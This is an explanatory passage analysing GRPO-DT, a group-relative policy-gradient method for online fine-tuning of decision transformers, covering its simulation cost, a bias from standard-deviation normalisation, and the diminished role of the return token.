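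In further tests, training worked less well when the continuations in a group began from different states, when they were much shorter or longer than the chosen length, and when the program followed them for too few extra steps. Choosing reset points at random slowed learning. The method also improved Reinformer, the model that predicts its own high targets. Most of these tests used one dataset each.

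No one appears to have independently replicated the paper by October 2026. The August 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites it but still treats how to adapt such models after deployment as an open question.

### The cost of resets

GRPO-DT replaces a value function with a large amount of simulation. In Hopper, it takes up to about 212,000 steps per iteration (512 continuations of up to 415 steps each), compared with at most 1,000 for the online decision transformer.

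Luo and Zhu say their methods use several to tens of times more interaction than the others, which seems low for GRPO-DT unless most continuations end early. Their plots don't show this difference because they measure progress against iterations. However, GRPO-DT makes far fewer updates, with 8 batches per iteration compared with 300. This tradeoff works well when simulation is fast, but poorly for a physical robot.

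A physical robot also cannot return to exactly the same mid-stride position eight times. For such cases, Luo and Zhu offer a variant that samples eight actions in one state and compares their values under a TD3 value function. It performed well on Ant's medium-replay data, the only dataset they tested it on. But it needs the kind of learned value function that GRPO-DT was meant to avoid, so it has the same risk of misjudging actions.

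### Does the group comparison maximise expected return?

A policy gradient normally raises expected return, but dividing by the standard deviation of each group's returns can change which action it favours when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose action D always earns 9, while action C has an 80% chance of earning 10 and otherwise earns nothing, for an average of 8. Each group contains four continuations that take C and four that take D.

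In 41% of such groups, all four Cs win. The returns then differ by only one point, but dividing by their standard deviation of 0.5 gives each C an advantage of +1. In another 41%, one C loses, which raises the standard deviation to 3.2, and the Cs' average advantage is only −0.24. Over all possible outcomes, C has an average advantage of +0.22, so the update favours C although D earns more. Without dividing by the standard deviation, C's average advantage would be −0.5, and the update would correctly favour D.

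PPO-DT also rescales its advantages, but across a whole batch, so a group with nearly equal returns does not gain extra weight. The running tasks have too little randomness to show how serious the problem is.

### What remains of the return token

During online training with GRPO-DT, every Hopper episode starts with a target return of 7,200, from which the program subtracts each reward as before. In most tasks the model receives only the current step as input online, so the return token only indicates how much reward it has already earned. At the end of a good episode the token is still above 3,000, and the training objective does not penalise this shortfall from the target.

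The number 7,200 has no special role in this objective either. If the program added 1,000 to every return token and adjusted the network's input layer to compensate, the policy and its expected return would stay the same. Under the imitation loss, different return labels at least marked different behaviour in the data. With one fixed starting target and no relabelling, the gradient trains a single policy to earn more reward.

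The resulting model is therefore still return-conditioned in its architecture and pretraining, but no longer in its training objective. Online training starts from the policy that the pretrained model follows when given a high target return. It is unclear whether a lower target would still produce a lower return after online training, because updates at one target change weights that all targets share. Luo and Zhu did not test this, and their ablations do not include a model without a return token.

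The TD3 version keeps more of the original idea, because its imitation term still links each return to the actions that earned it. But its value term pushes actions towards higher value even when the return token is set low, so a larger $\alpha$ should weaken the token's effect. On some of the hand tasks, Yan and colleagues also combined the same transformer with TD3 and ordinary cloning, without return conditioning. This version improved but did worse than the one with returns. They argue that the return token helps by letting the model favour good episodes when it imitates. GRPO-DT no longer imitates during online training, so the token cannot help it in this way after pretraining.
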